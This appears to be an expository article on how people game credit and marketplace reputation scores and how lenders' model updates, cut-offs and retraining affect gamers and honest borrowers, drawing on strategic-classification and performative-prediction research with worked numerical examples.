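# Gaming credit and reputation scores, and what happens to those who game when the model changes

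## How scores are built, gamed and updated

A score is a number or grade that a lender, online platform or government computes from records about a person or business and uses to decide how to treat them. Banks use credit scores to approve loans and set interest rates. Marketplaces use reputation scores, usually built from customer ratings, to decide which sellers a shopper sees first. Both scores are proxies for behavior the score-keeper cannot yet observe, namely whether a borrower will repay or whether a seller will ship what the listing shows.

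Some people raise their scores without becoming more reliable, which is called gaming or manipulation. Score-keepers change how they compute or police scores, sometimes in response to gaming and sometimes for other reasons. These changes may leave people who spent money or took risks to fit the old model worse off, along with others who never gamed it.

### How a credit score is made

Statistical credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large American retailers and finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). A model builder takes a sample of old credit files as they stood on one date and checks how those borrowers behaved over the next 18 to 24 months. The builder then labels each borrower "good" or "bad", where bad commonly means a payment at least 90 days late or something worse, such as bankruptcy.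 Because defaults are rare, a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 bads in the sample.

The builder then turns each file into features, single recorded facts that may help predict the outcome. Examples from the Federal Reserve are the number of accounts and the months since the latest missed payment. Credit files can yield hundreds of features, but a typical model keeps eight to fifteen. The builder usually splits a feature such as credit utilization (the balance on a card divided by its limit) into ranges, for instance above 90 percent, 50 to 90 percent, and below 50 percent. Each range carries a number of points, and a person's score is the sum of the points for the ranges they fall into.

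The points come from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. If *p* is the probability that a borrower turns out good, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

where each *x* is a feature and each *b* is its weight, meaning how much that feature moves the score. A weight of 0.7 on a yes-or-no feature, for example, doubles the odds of repayment for people who have it. The builder checks the result on files held back from the estimation and rescales it to a familiar range. For the most common score from FICO, the company whose scores most American lenders use, that range is 300 to 850. Payment history accounts for about 35 percent of the FICO score's predictive accuracy, indebtedness for 30 percent and length of credit history for 15 percent. The types of credit a person uses and the pursuit of new credit supply about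 10 percent each.

According to FICO figures reported by the Federal Reserve, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among those scoring 760 or more. Even in the lowest group, most new accounts did not go bad.

The lender still has to choose a cut-off, the score at which its decision changes from refusal to approval or from one interest rate to another. Lenders set it according to how much risk they want. Because points add up, strength in one feature offsets weakness in another, so an applicant 15 points short can look for those points in whichever features are easiest to improve. Under the older system of hurdles, such offsetting was often impossible, because a loan officer could reject an application for failing a single test.

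### How a reputation score differs

After a sale, a ride or a stay, the customer leaves a rating, typically one to five stars. The platform averages the ratings, sometimes giving recent ones more weight, and ranks sellers partly by the result. The ratings are users' opinions, and the platform often has no later event to check them against, as a lender does when a borrower defaults. A seller can rise in the ranking only if another falls.

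An average is easy to move when there are few ratings. A seller with 20 honest ratings averaging 4.0 who adds five false five-star ratings reaches 4.2. If the seller had 400 honest ratings with the same average, the five false ones would raise it only to 4.01. Newcomers, about whom the platform knows least, can therefore shift a feature by a given amount with the least money, time or risk.

### Gaming and improvement

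Improvement means raising a feature by changing the underlying quality. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that sets premiums using a car's colour and its number of safety features, both of which correlate with claims. A driver who installs safety features has improved, because they get a lower premium and also become less likely to file a claim. Choosing a different colour is gaming, because it lowers the premium without changing how likely the driver is to file a claim.

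Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction exact. They suppose that a person with features *x* makes whatever change *a* yields the largest value of *f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*), the score after the change minus the cost of making it. Let *Y* be the quality the score should predict. The improvement that a scoring rule *f* brings about is then

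*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people respond to *f*] − E[*Y* before]

where E denotes an average over the population. If *I*(*f*) is above zero the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Since this is an average, a rule can pass the test while plenty of individuals game it.

Past data may not show whether people who raise their scores are gaming or improving. Suppose an employer notices that good programmers contribute more to open-source software and starts to score applicants on their contributions. Extra contributions make applicants better programmers if contributing builds skill, but raise only their scores if skill is what leads people to contribute. The employer would see the same correlation either way. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that encourage improvement is, in general, as hard as working out what causes what. Dropping every feature that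 does not cause the outcome does not avoid this problem, because a rule that uses only a non-causal feature can still encourage improvement if people find it easier to raise the feature and the real quality together than to fake the feature alone.

Paying down a credit card just before the issuer reports the balance is a borderline case of gaming. Suppose a cardholder owes $1,900 on a $2,000 limit. Paying $1,000 a few days early lowers the reported utilization from 95 percent to 45 percent, which moves it from the worst of the three ranges above to the best. If the cardholder would have paid the $1,000 on the due date anyway, their ability to repay has hardly changed. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) lists adjusting credit utilization among applicants' strategic responses and notes that classical models treat such responses as manipulation. Yet Citi's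 *Is It Good to Pay Your Credit Card Early?* (2025), an advice page for the bank's customers, recommends paying before the statement closes, partly to lower reported utilization.

Paying early can reasonably be defended, because a balance alone does not show whether the cardholder clears it every month, and many credit files omit the amount the person actually paid. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the share of card accounts with reported payment amounts peaked at 88 percent at the end of 2013 and later fell to 40 percent. American Banker's *CFPB hammers big card issuers for 'suppressing' credit reporting data* names Citigroup among six large issuers that, by the bureau's account, never reported the amounts or stopped around 2013. The bureau estimated that millions of cardholders could gain at least 20 points if issuers reported them. An early payment may make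 the file more accurate for someone who always pays in full, but it makes the file less accurate for someone who borrows from a relative for a week to clear the balance, and only facts outside the file distinguish the two cases.

The word "gaming" also implies blame. Miller and colleagues point out that this blame usually reflects the viewpoint of whoever runs the system. In its strict sense, the word describes only what happened to the feature and to the quality it is meant to measure.

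### Four kinds of gaming

*Timing* means arranging for a feature to look good when it counts. The early card payment is an example when it misleads. Kühne and colleagues cite another from car insurance, in which drivers changed how they drove while an insurer monitored them for a limited period, and the insurer's predictions got worse. The drivers really were careful during that period, but the insurer wrongly assumed they would continue to be.

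People can also *borrow or buy history*, for instance by piggybacking, which means joining someone else's credit card account so that its record appears in their own file. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) collects estimates of how much different methods raise scores, for use in a simulation. Manipulation, such as renting a place on a stranger's account, added roughly 7 to 45 points on average, and genuine steps such as repaying on time added 45 to 85. The figures are rough because their sources range from government studies to news reports and companies' web pages.

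*Removing bad records* is another way to game a score. Someone disputes a true entry in the hope that the credit bureau will delete it, or a badly rated seller closes an account and opens a new one. Disputing a false entry is not gaming, because correcting it makes the file more accurate, and American law gives people a free copy of their report each year partly so that they can find errors. But the two kinds of dispute may look much alike to the bureau.

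*Fake or traded ratings* are the form peculiar to platforms: sellers buy reviews, or two users agree to praise each other.

### Goodhart's law and the four kinds of update

Goodhart's law is the standard statement of why gaming matters to the score-keeper. It holds that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a paper on monetary policy for a 1975 conference called by the Reserve Bank of Australia. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he considered it a throwaway remark. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

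In credit scoring, the pattern that Goodhart's law describes is the link between features and repayment in old files, and the pressure on it comes from the cut-off score. The law is an adage and doesn't specify how fast that link weakens. Lenders have used credit scores for well over half a century and still find them worth paying for. How much predictive value a feature loses depends on how many people can change it, how much money or effort that takes, and how the score-keeper responds.

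A response, or model update, may consist of *changed weights*. The Federal Reserve found that builders had no fixed timetable for re-estimating credit models, but typically did so every couple of years. The recent data used in this retraining may already contain gaming. Suppose that 1,000 borrowers have an account more than ten years old and that 30 of them default, a rate of 3 percent. Then 200 more people pay to be added to old accounts, and 40 of them default, raising the group's rate to 70 in 1,200, or 5.8 percent. If borrowers without an old account default at 5 percent, a model retrained on this feature alone would treat an old account as a sign of higher risk, even for the 1,000 who did not pay for theirs.

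A large update now under way in the American mortgage market centres on *new features*. For decades, lenders selling loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had to use a single model, Classic FICO, according to *Credit Scores* by the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the two companies. FHFA approved a rival, VantageScore 4.0, for wide use in September 2026. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that FICO's own successor, FICO 10T, is scheduled for pilot loans in December 2027 and broad use the following September if the dates hold. *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T* (Finkelstein, 2026) notes that VantageScore's developer had already released version 5.0 by July 2026.

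FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 both use trended data, a record of how balances move over time, where Classic FICO uses a snapshot. Both also consider rent, according to Fannie Mae's *FAQs* (2026). VantageScore's *Releasing The Power of Trended Credit Data* presents trended data as a way to separate people who pay off their cards from people who cannot, and claims up to 20 percent better prediction among low-risk borrowers, though VantageScore is describing its own product. A borrower who makes a single well-timed payment will now have a score that also reflects months of higher balances. The regulator and the developers present the change as a gain in accuracy, so an update can defeat a gaming tactic even if no one designed it to.

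The same update also changes the scores of people who never gamed them. Once quotes a mortgage executive who described borrowers with, say, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A veteran loan originator said that people with long, full credit files, the originator included, can score lower on VantageScore 4.0 than on Classic FICO. These remarks from people in the trade do not establish how common either case is.

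A lender can also *move the cut-off* without building a new model. Or the score-keeper can introduce *penalties for detected gaming*. For example, a platform may delete suspect reviews, push the seller down the ranking or post a warning on the page. Penalties depend on a judgement that a particular person gamed the score, and any detection method will sometimes lead to innocent people being penalised.

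### How an update can hurt those who gamed

The mildest harm is a wasted fee, as when someone pays to be added to an old account and the next model gives no points for such accounts. A worse harm occurs when a signal that once helped begins to count against the people who have it, as in the example of the 1,200 borrowers. A penalty can do more lasting damage, because a seller may remain marked as a manipulator long after the false reviews have disappeared.

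The remaining harm can affect nearly everyone, even if nobody detects the gaming. Suppose a lender's cut-off is 660 and many applicants learn to add 20 points. The lender sees more defaults just above the cut-off and raises it to 680. A borrower who scores 665 without gaming would have got the loan if gaming had never been possible. Now that borrower must game the score up to 685, and keep gaming to avoid being refused. In the model of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, a lender that anticipates gaming sets a higher cut-off than one that ignores it, and under their assumptions more qualified applicants manipulate their scores as a result.

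This last borrower is in a trap, which here means that a person who gamed is worse off than if gaming had never been possible, or cannot stop without loss. Someone who bought a better score, got cheaper credit for two years and then lost the advantage has had a setback, but may still be ahead overall.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can observe how the same people would have fared without gaming, so researchers use several kinds of evidence to study traps. With formal models, they can describe that world and prove that a trap follows from stated assumptions, though those assumptions may not fit any actual lender. In a field experiment, they can randomly assign people to different scoring rules and measure what they do, but only in one place and for the stakes offered. Credit records cover millions of borrowers and link scores to later defaults, but they seldom show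 why a feature changed. Platform data can show ratings and sales before and after a crackdown, but researchers must first decide which reviews were fake.

Fieldwork describes people's motives and beliefs, but its samples are too small to estimate rates. Court and regulatory files describe tactics and sums of money in detail, but mostly for people who were caught. Trust experiments measure whether strangers with scores deal more honestly with one another, often in a laboratory and with small amounts of money.

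## Formal models: who gains and who loses when everyone expects gaming

Theorists usually treat gaming as a contest between two players who move in turn. The score-keeper first publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether changing a feature is worth the money or effort. Computer scientists call this set-up strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, illustrated it with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school looking for able pupils might count the books. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

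### A published rule and a best response

In the formal version, the score-keeper publishes a rule *f*, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. As in Miller and colleagues' formula, each person then makes the change that gives the best result after subtracting its cost. Game theorists call this the person's best response to the rule. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale, so a rejected person changes features only if they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2. A person whom the rule already accepts changes nothing. The score-keeper wants to make the right decision for people's original features as often as possible.

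The solution is easy to find for books. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils from homes with at least 50 books deserve a place, and that every family would buy up to 30 books to get one. The school should publish a cut-off of 80. A family with 55 books buys another 25 and gets in. A family with 45 would have to buy 35, so they stay out. The school admits the pupils it wanted, but every deserving family with fewer than 80 books has to buy more.

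Hardt and colleagues proved that a score-keeper can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when costs work this way, with each state's cost the same however a person reached it. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard for cost functions in general, so computer scientists do not expect an efficient method. Their theory assumes that people know the rule and that the score-keeper knows what gaming costs. To test how much the second assumption matters, they deliberately used somewhat inaccurate costs on review spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their rule still classified more accurately than a standard one, even when there was little gaming.

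The score-keeper in this game commits to a rule. Many real score-keepers instead re-estimate the rule from the data people produce, and people then respond to the new rule. If this retraining settles down, it reaches an equilibrium, where the rule is the best prediction given how people behave and no one can do better by behaving differently under that rule. The next three examples are invented, and the first two describe equilibria.

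### Example 1: everyone can game

Suppose a lender scores borrowers with the formula 500 + 2*x*, the best predictor of their quality in files from before anyone gamed. Each borrower can inflate the feature *x* by exactly 20. The fees and trouble of doing so are as bad for them as losing 15 points, but the score rises by 40, so everyone does it. The lender then finds that borrowers with a recorded *x* of 70 repay as borrowers with an *x* of 50 used to. It re-estimates the model and gets 460 + 2*x*, which has the same weight on *x* but a constant 40 points lower.

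A borrower whose true *x* is 50 now games up to 70 and scores 460 + 140 = 600. That is the same score as before anyone gamed, but the borrower is 15 points worse off because of the cost of gaming. A borrower who stays honest scores 460 + 100 = 560 and is even worse off. Borrowers are trapped, because anyone who stops gaming alone saves 15 points but loses 40. The lender has no reason to change the rule either, because everyone who games gets exactly the right score.

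Economists call the mechanism signal jamming. In Bengt Holmström's early model of managers' careers, managers put in extra effort to look talented, but employers expect this and discount the results. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the published model and found that its results stay qualitatively the same.

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) applied the idea to company earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings by in effect borrowing from next year's, for example by charging high prices now and losing customers later. Investors can't see the borrowing, but they know why managers do it and subtract the amount they expect. A manager who did not borrow would then look worse than they are. Stein describes managers as "trapped" and compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone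 would prefer that managers didn't borrow and investors didn't subtract anything, but if investors took earnings at face value, each manager would have a reason to inflate them.

The model also gives the size of the waste. If managers expect to sell a fraction π of their shares at the market price, they go on borrowing until the last extra dollar of earnings today costs

*c*′(*b*) = (1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/*r*)

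dollars next year. Here *r* is the discount rate on the company's stock, and α measures how far investors' forecasts move with current earnings, so it plays the same part as a weight in a credit score. Take *r* = 10 percent, π = 10 percent and α = 0.2, which are again invented numbers. Managers will give up about $1.47 next year to show one more dollar now, when the fair price is $1.10. A larger α makes this worse. The result depends on the borrowing being invisible. Investors can see whether a company builds a factory, so cancelling one would not mislead them in the same way.

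Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, applied the argument to lending. Their lender estimates the chance of repayment as *F*(*a* + *bx*), where *F* turns a score into a probability, and sets each interest rate to break even on average. Borrowers may add a fixed amount δ to *x*, at a cost that varies from person to person and that the lender cannot observe. Gamba and Hennessy found an equilibrium in which every borrower manipulates, the weight on *x* stays at *b*, and the intercept falls to *a* − *b*δ. With *b* = 2 and δ = 20, the intercept falls by 40, as in example 1. The lender then predicts defaults as well as it would if nobody could manipulate.

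This equilibrium exists only if the highest manipulation cost in the population is below what the safest borrower saves in interest by gaming. The safest borrowers gain least from gaming because raising the estimated chance of repayment from 90 to 100 percent cuts a break-even interest rate by less than raising it from 70 to 80 percent. Under a somewhat stronger version of this cost condition, the lender moves from the old model to the new equilibrium by re-estimating once.

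The lender's predictions stay accurate because everyone shifts *x* by the same amount. In Gamba and Hennessy's simulations with yes-or-no manipulation, prediction error came from differences between borrowers in how much they gamed, and it fell again once nearly all of them were gaming.

### Example 2: only half can game

The true score is still 500 + 2*x* and the cost is still 15 points, but now only half of borrowers game. The rest may not know how or may be unwilling. In each group, half of the borrowers have a true *x* of 50 and half have a true *x* of 70.

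Borrowers who can game raise a true 50 to a recorded 70 and a true 70 to a recorded 90. A recorded 70 may now come from a borrower with a true 70 who didn't game or one with a true 50 who did. The true values average 60, so the lender scores a recorded 70 at 620. Only borrowers with a true 70 reach 90, so a recorded 90 scores 640, and a recorded 50 still scores 600. All three scores lie on the line 550 + *x*, where *x* is the recorded value, so re-estimation has cut the weight on *x* from 2 to 1.

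| Borrower | Recorded *x* | Score | Cost of gaming | Change from a world without gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 50, cannot game | 50 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| True 50, games | 70 | 620 | 15 | +5 |
| True 70, cannot game | 70 | 620 | 0 | −20 |
| True 70, games | 90 | 640 | 15 | −15 |

Nobody gains by switching. Gaming earns 20 points and costs 15, so anyone who stopped would be 5 points worse off. The lender cannot improve its predictions either if it sees only *x*. Scores average 620 with or without gaming, so the 20 points that gaming 50s gain, before costs, come from honest 70s. The 70s who game get their proper score of 640 but bear the cost of gaming.

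The same numbers also allow a second equilibrium, in which the 70s who could game hold back. Borrowers with a recorded 70 then have an average true quality of about 63.3 and score about 627. If the lender would give 640 to anyone with a recorded 90, a 70 would gain only 13 points by gaming, at a cost of 15, so holding back makes sense. The 50s who game gain about 12 points after costs, and all the 70s lose about 13. Which 70s lose most therefore depends on what everyone expects of everyone else, but in both equilibria low-quality borrowers who game gain and honest high-quality borrowers lose.

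*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) presents a general model in which people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. An observer who sees only the total can't separate the two. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from behavior about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the same record to more observers can therefore make it less informative for those who already use it. For example, if landlords and insurers start to look at a feature that lenders rely on, more people have reason to inflate it, and lenders may learn less from it.

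The loss of information comes from differences in gaming ability. If everyone in example 2 were equally able to game, the lender would have accurate scores, as in example 1. Older signalling models, following the economist Michael Spence, avoid the loss by assuming instead that people of higher quality always find it easier to raise the signal a little further, so the signal still sorts people correctly. That assumption may be reasonable for an exam, but it's less plausible when a service sells the same feature to anybody who pays.

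### Example 3: a feature changes sign

The earlier example of bought places on old accounts showed that retraining can turn a helpful feature into a harmful one. A fuller set of numbers shows who loses by it and how many buyers it takes. Take a population of 10,000 and a feature that a borrower either has or lacks, again a very old account. At first 400 people have it and 95 percent of them repay. The rate among the other 9,600 is 87 percent, so the lender adds points for having the feature. Then 600 people buy it, and only 70 percent of these buyers repay. Buyers now make up 60 percent of the 1,000 holders, whose repayment rate is

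0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 95 = 80 percent

while the 9,000 people without the feature repay at 88 percent.

Once the lender retrains, the genuine holders, who repay at 95 percent, rank below people who never had an old account. The buyers also lose, because the lender now predicts that they will repay at 80 percent and would have predicted 87 percent if nobody had been able to buy. They are stuck with the lower prediction unless they can get rid of the old account, although 80 percent is still higher than their actual repayment rate of 70 percent.

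The sign changes only if buyers are worse risks than people without the feature. If buyers had repaid at 88 percent, the same rate as non-holders, holders would have averaged about 91 percent, and the feature would have lost some of its weight but stayed positive. At the rates in the example, with non-holders at 88 percent, the sign flips once buyers make up more than 28 percent of holders.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this as a correlation between quality and gaming ability. They consider a negative correlation plausible for sellers who pay for fake reviews, because less scrupulous sellers may also cut corners on the product. In slides on the same work, Frankel and Kartik (2020) add that if the correlation is negative and the weight is large enough, a higher recorded value indicates lower quality.

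Example 3 shows the situation after one retraining, which can't last. Once the feature lowers a score, nobody will acquire it, and those who have it will drop it if they can, so the data will change again.

### Committing to a lower weight

The lender in example 2 could do better by promising to rely less on *x*. Suppose it publishes 575 + 0.75*x* and sticks to it. Adding 20 to *x* now earns 15 points, which just covers the cost, so assume nobody games. True 50s score 612.5 and true 70s score 627.5. Every score is wrong by 12.5 points, but in the equilibrium in the table, half the scores were right and half were wrong by 20. The average squared error falls from 200 to about 156. Honest 70s lose 12.5 points instead of 20, and nobody spends anything on gaming.

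The improvement depends on how the lender measures mistakes. A lower weight raises the plain average error from 10 points to 12.5, but it reduces the squared error because squaring counts one mistake of 20 points as worse than two of 10.

The promise is also hard to keep. When nobody games, the data are clean, and the lender can see that the best weight is 2. If it switches to that weight, borrowers have a reason to game again.

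Frankel and Kartik proved a general version for straight-line rules. The score-keeper gives each person β*x* + β₀, and a person's recorded feature is

*x* = η + *m*βγ

where η is the natural action the score-keeper wants to know, γ is gaming ability and *m* is how easy the feature is to manipulate. A higher weight β thus produces more gaming, and more of it from people with a high γ. Accuracy is again a matter of squared error.

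In the main numerical case, η and γ have the same variance and are uncorrelated. A naive score-keeper who estimates the rule from clean data uses a weight of 1. One who keeps re-estimating until the rule and the data agree ends up at the equilibrium weight, about 0.68. The best weight to commit to is about 0.59. Once people respond to that weight, the new data would support a weight of about 0.74, so the score-keeper knowingly underuses the data.

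At the equilibrium weight of 0.68, the score-keeper makes the best possible use of the data it has, so a very small cut in the weight barely harms its predictions. The same cut reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative, and this gain outweighs the harm. A slightly lower weight is therefore always an improvement, though a weight of zero would discard the information.

The gain from commitment varies a lot. With these weights and the best intercept in each case, Frankel and Kartik's formula gives a loss of 0.32 at the equilibrium and 0.29 under commitment. Ignoring the data or using the naive weight gives a loss of 1. Commitment removes only about 9 percent of the equilibrium loss in this example, but when gaming ability and quality have a strong negative correlation, Frankel and Kartik found cases where the equilibrium rule is almost useless and the committed rule is almost perfect.

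Their result assumes that the score-keeper cares about η and not about γ. A college might reasonably value the ability to prepare for a test, since it may help a student later. If the score-keeper cares enough about that ability, the result can reverse and a higher weight becomes better. The result also assumes that gaming is pure waste. If the effort is partly productive, the score-keeper has a reason to raise the weight.

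A marketplace or a government sets its own rule and may be able to commit to it. A bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose business to competitors, so Frankel and Kartik treat the equilibrium weight as a prediction of what a competitive credit market will do, and the lower weight as one that regulation might achieve.

*Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024) models a lender that draws on a borrower's digital profile. If borrowers can observe how much data the lender collects, the lender voluntarily limits how much it collects, even when extra data is free, because collecting more would provoke more manipulation. If borrowers can't observe this, a promise of restraint won't change their behavior, and the lender tends to use all the data available.

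### When a higher weight is better

Gamba and Hennessy found that a lender with the power to commit should sometimes do the opposite and raise the weight. To see why, suppose the half of borrowers in example 2 who could not game now can, but will do so only if it raises their score by more than 45 points. The equilibrium in the table still holds, because gaming earns them only 20. But the lender could now publish 436 + 2.3*x*. Adding 20 to *x* earns 46 points under this rule, so everyone games. Every recorded *x* is then exactly 20 too high, and the lower intercept corrects for it. Borrowers whose true *x* is 50 score 597 and those whose true *x* is 70 score 643, each within 3 points of the truth.

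The lender gets nearly perfect scores, but borrowers spend an average of 30 points each to produce them. A borrower with a true 50 and the high cost ends up with 597 − 45 = 552, compared with 600 without gaming. The lender in this example, like Frankel and Kartik's score-keeper, counts only accuracy. A regulator who also counted what borrowers spend might well prefer the flat rule with a weight of 0.75, despite its errors.

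In Gamba and Hennessy's own simulations, the lender adjusts the weight on a feature to make borrowers behave alike. Whether it does better to raise or cut the weight depends on how well the clean feature predicts repayment. If the feature predicts weakly, few borrowers would game it anyway, and the lender cuts the weight to discourage those few. If it predicts strongly, most would game it, and the lender raises the weight so that the rest do too.

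This depends on manipulation being a yes-or-no choice of fixed size. Gamba and Hennessy also tried costs that rise with the square of the amount of manipulation, so that each borrower chooses how much to manipulate. The committed rule and the equilibrium rule were then almost identical, probably because all borrowers in those simulations had the same cost parameter, which left little difference in gaming ability for a lower weight to suppress.

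Even after a score-keeper decides to lower its weights, the right way to do so depends on how steeply manipulation costs rise. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers two standard methods of shrinking weights, which statisticians normally use to keep a model from fitting noise. It links Ridge, which shrinks all the weights, to costs that rise with the square of manipulation, and Lasso, which can set some weights to zero, to extremely steep costs. A lender therefore needs to know what gaming costs its borrowers before it can choose well between the two methods, and few have measured this outside the Kenyan field experiment described later.

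Making a feature harder to game can also backfire. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers found that partly cleaning up a measure can increase gaming where the score sets a price, such as an interest rate. This happens when most of the variation in the measure already comes from gaming. The market's trust in the measure then rises faster than the measure's exposure to gaming falls, so inflating it brings a larger reward than before. Cleaning up the measure never has this effect where the score only decides who gets a fixed number of places. This suggests that a partial fix is riskier for loan pricing than for a marketplace that ranks sellers.

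A lender that knows what causes repayment could also base its predictions on those causes alone. Kühne and colleagues point out that borrowers then cannot change their predictions by altering mere consequences or correlates of repayment. They also showed that the lender can safely keep some useful features that are not causes, roughly those that borrowers cannot influence.

### What stricter cut-offs cost honest people

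A lower weight protects honest people by reducing the reward for gaming. But many decisions are yes or no, and a lender can't change how much a loan is worth to the applicant. The lender can only raise the cutoff, as the school did when it asked for 80 books.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measured what this does to people who deserve acceptance. They define the social burden of a rule as

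*B*(*f*) = E[smallest cost of reaching acceptance | the person deserves it]

where E again denotes an average. Without gaming, the most accurate cut-off accepts everyone who is at least 50 percent likely to repay. Milli and colleagues proved that when people game, a score-keeper can beat the accuracy of that cut-off only by raising it, and that any such gain in accuracy increases the social burden. A score-keeper who commits to the most accurate rule imposes the largest burden of any sensible choice. One who merely responds to people's behavior may settle at a lower cut-off, so in this setting commitment can be bad for honest people.

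The burden may also fall unevenly. Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, but any given change in features is 1.5 times as burdensome for the second group as for the first. If the average burden is 10 for the first group, it is 15 for the second. A stricter cut-off that doubles the first group's burden to 20 raises the second's to 30, so the gap grows from 5 to 10. Milli and colleagues proved that a stricter cut-off also widens the gap when changes are equally burdensome for both groups but deserving members of one start out with lower scores.

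Milli and colleagues looked for that second pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming a constant cost per point, the researchers found that the gap in burden between the two groups grew as the cut-off rose, and grew faster when points were more expensive. The difference in scores comes from real records, but the cost per point is assumed, so the calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars.

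The proofs assume that reaching a higher likelihood of repayment always takes more resources and that moving to a lower one takes none. They also treat the resources used to reach the cut-off as a pure loss. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh dropped that last assumption and let people choose between manipulation and real improvement, which took more resources but was likely to raise the score further. In their model, a stricter cut-off led some unqualified applicants to become more creditworthy, because manipulation was no longer likely to get them far enough. But applicants who were already creditworthy and fell just short of the cut-off still had to use resources to reach it.

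## Models of repeated updating, secrecy and advice that expires

Even if gaming and scoring have an equilibrium, borrowers and lenders may never reach it. When someone pays to raise a feature, retraining may change that feature's weight before they apply.

### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. Gaming is one example, since people respond to a score by changing their features. A score can also change the outcome. If a bank charges an applicant more because they look risky, the higher payments make default more likely.

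Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this second effect with a biased coin, but their formula applies equally well to borrowers. Suppose that two groups would repay at rates of 70 and 30 percent if scores had no effect on them. Suppose also that better terms raise a borrower's chance of repaying by a fifth of the amount by which the lender's prediction exceeds 50 percent, and worse terms lower it by a fifth of the shortfall. A lender that keeps retraining will end up predicting 75 and 25 percent. Both predictions will be correct, although the scoring caused part of the gap between the groups.

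To study retraining in general, let θ stand for the model's weights and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce when the lender uses those weights. Each round of retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on data from *D*(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same weights. This is the kind of equilibrium that the one-round models describe. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable model whenever

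ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the weights change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around the best weights, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. Frankel and Kartik's model uses γ and β with different meanings. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In the simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

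Both patterns appear in Frankel and Kartik's straight-line model. With quality and gaming ability distributed as in their main numerical case, retraining on data produced under a weight *w* gives a new weight of 1/(1 + *m*²*w*²), where *m* is again the ease of manipulation. If *m* is 1, a lender that starts with a weight of 1 moves to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and approaches the equilibrium weight of 0.68. If *m* is 3, the weights run 1, 0.1, 0.92, 0.12, 0.89 and eventually alternate between about 0.87 and 0.13. Borrowers inflate the feature while its weight is high, so the lender almost removes it from the score when it retrains. Borrowers then stop, and the lender brings the feature back after retraining on the clean data. A borrower who buys the feature while the weight is 0.87 and applies after the next update gets about a seventh of the points they paid for.

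Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring data set. Their simulated borrowers could shift three of ten features (credit utilization and the numbers of open credit lines and real estate loans) without changing whether they defaulted. The model settled within a few rounds when shifting these features was hard and failed to settle when it was easy. The features and defaults came from real records, but the researchers chose the formula for how borrowers respond.

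That formula is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights moves each borrower only a little. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, identifies this kind of assumption as the main difference between performative prediction and models that start from what people want. A cut-off can violate this assumption. If thousands of borrowers at 600 can add at most 20 points, raising the cut-off from 620 to 621 may stop all of them from gaming at once. Other researchers have extended the convergence result to several competing score-keepers and to populations that respond with a delay, according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), but each extension needs a similar assumption.

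Retraining also needs true outcomes, and a platform or employer may have few of them. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) considered a college that labels most of its past applicants with its own model and adds a few labels made by people. Applicants improve their features enough for last year's model to label nearly all of them as qualified, and training on those labels makes the next model accept more people. Xie and Zhang proved that the acceptance rate rises every year. Under some conditions the share of applicants who are really qualified falls after the first round, because easier acceptance gives them less reason to improve. In many of their data sets the model came close to accepting everyone when it had one human label for every 20 of its own. They assume that applicants really improve, so gaming would presumably make the labels worse.

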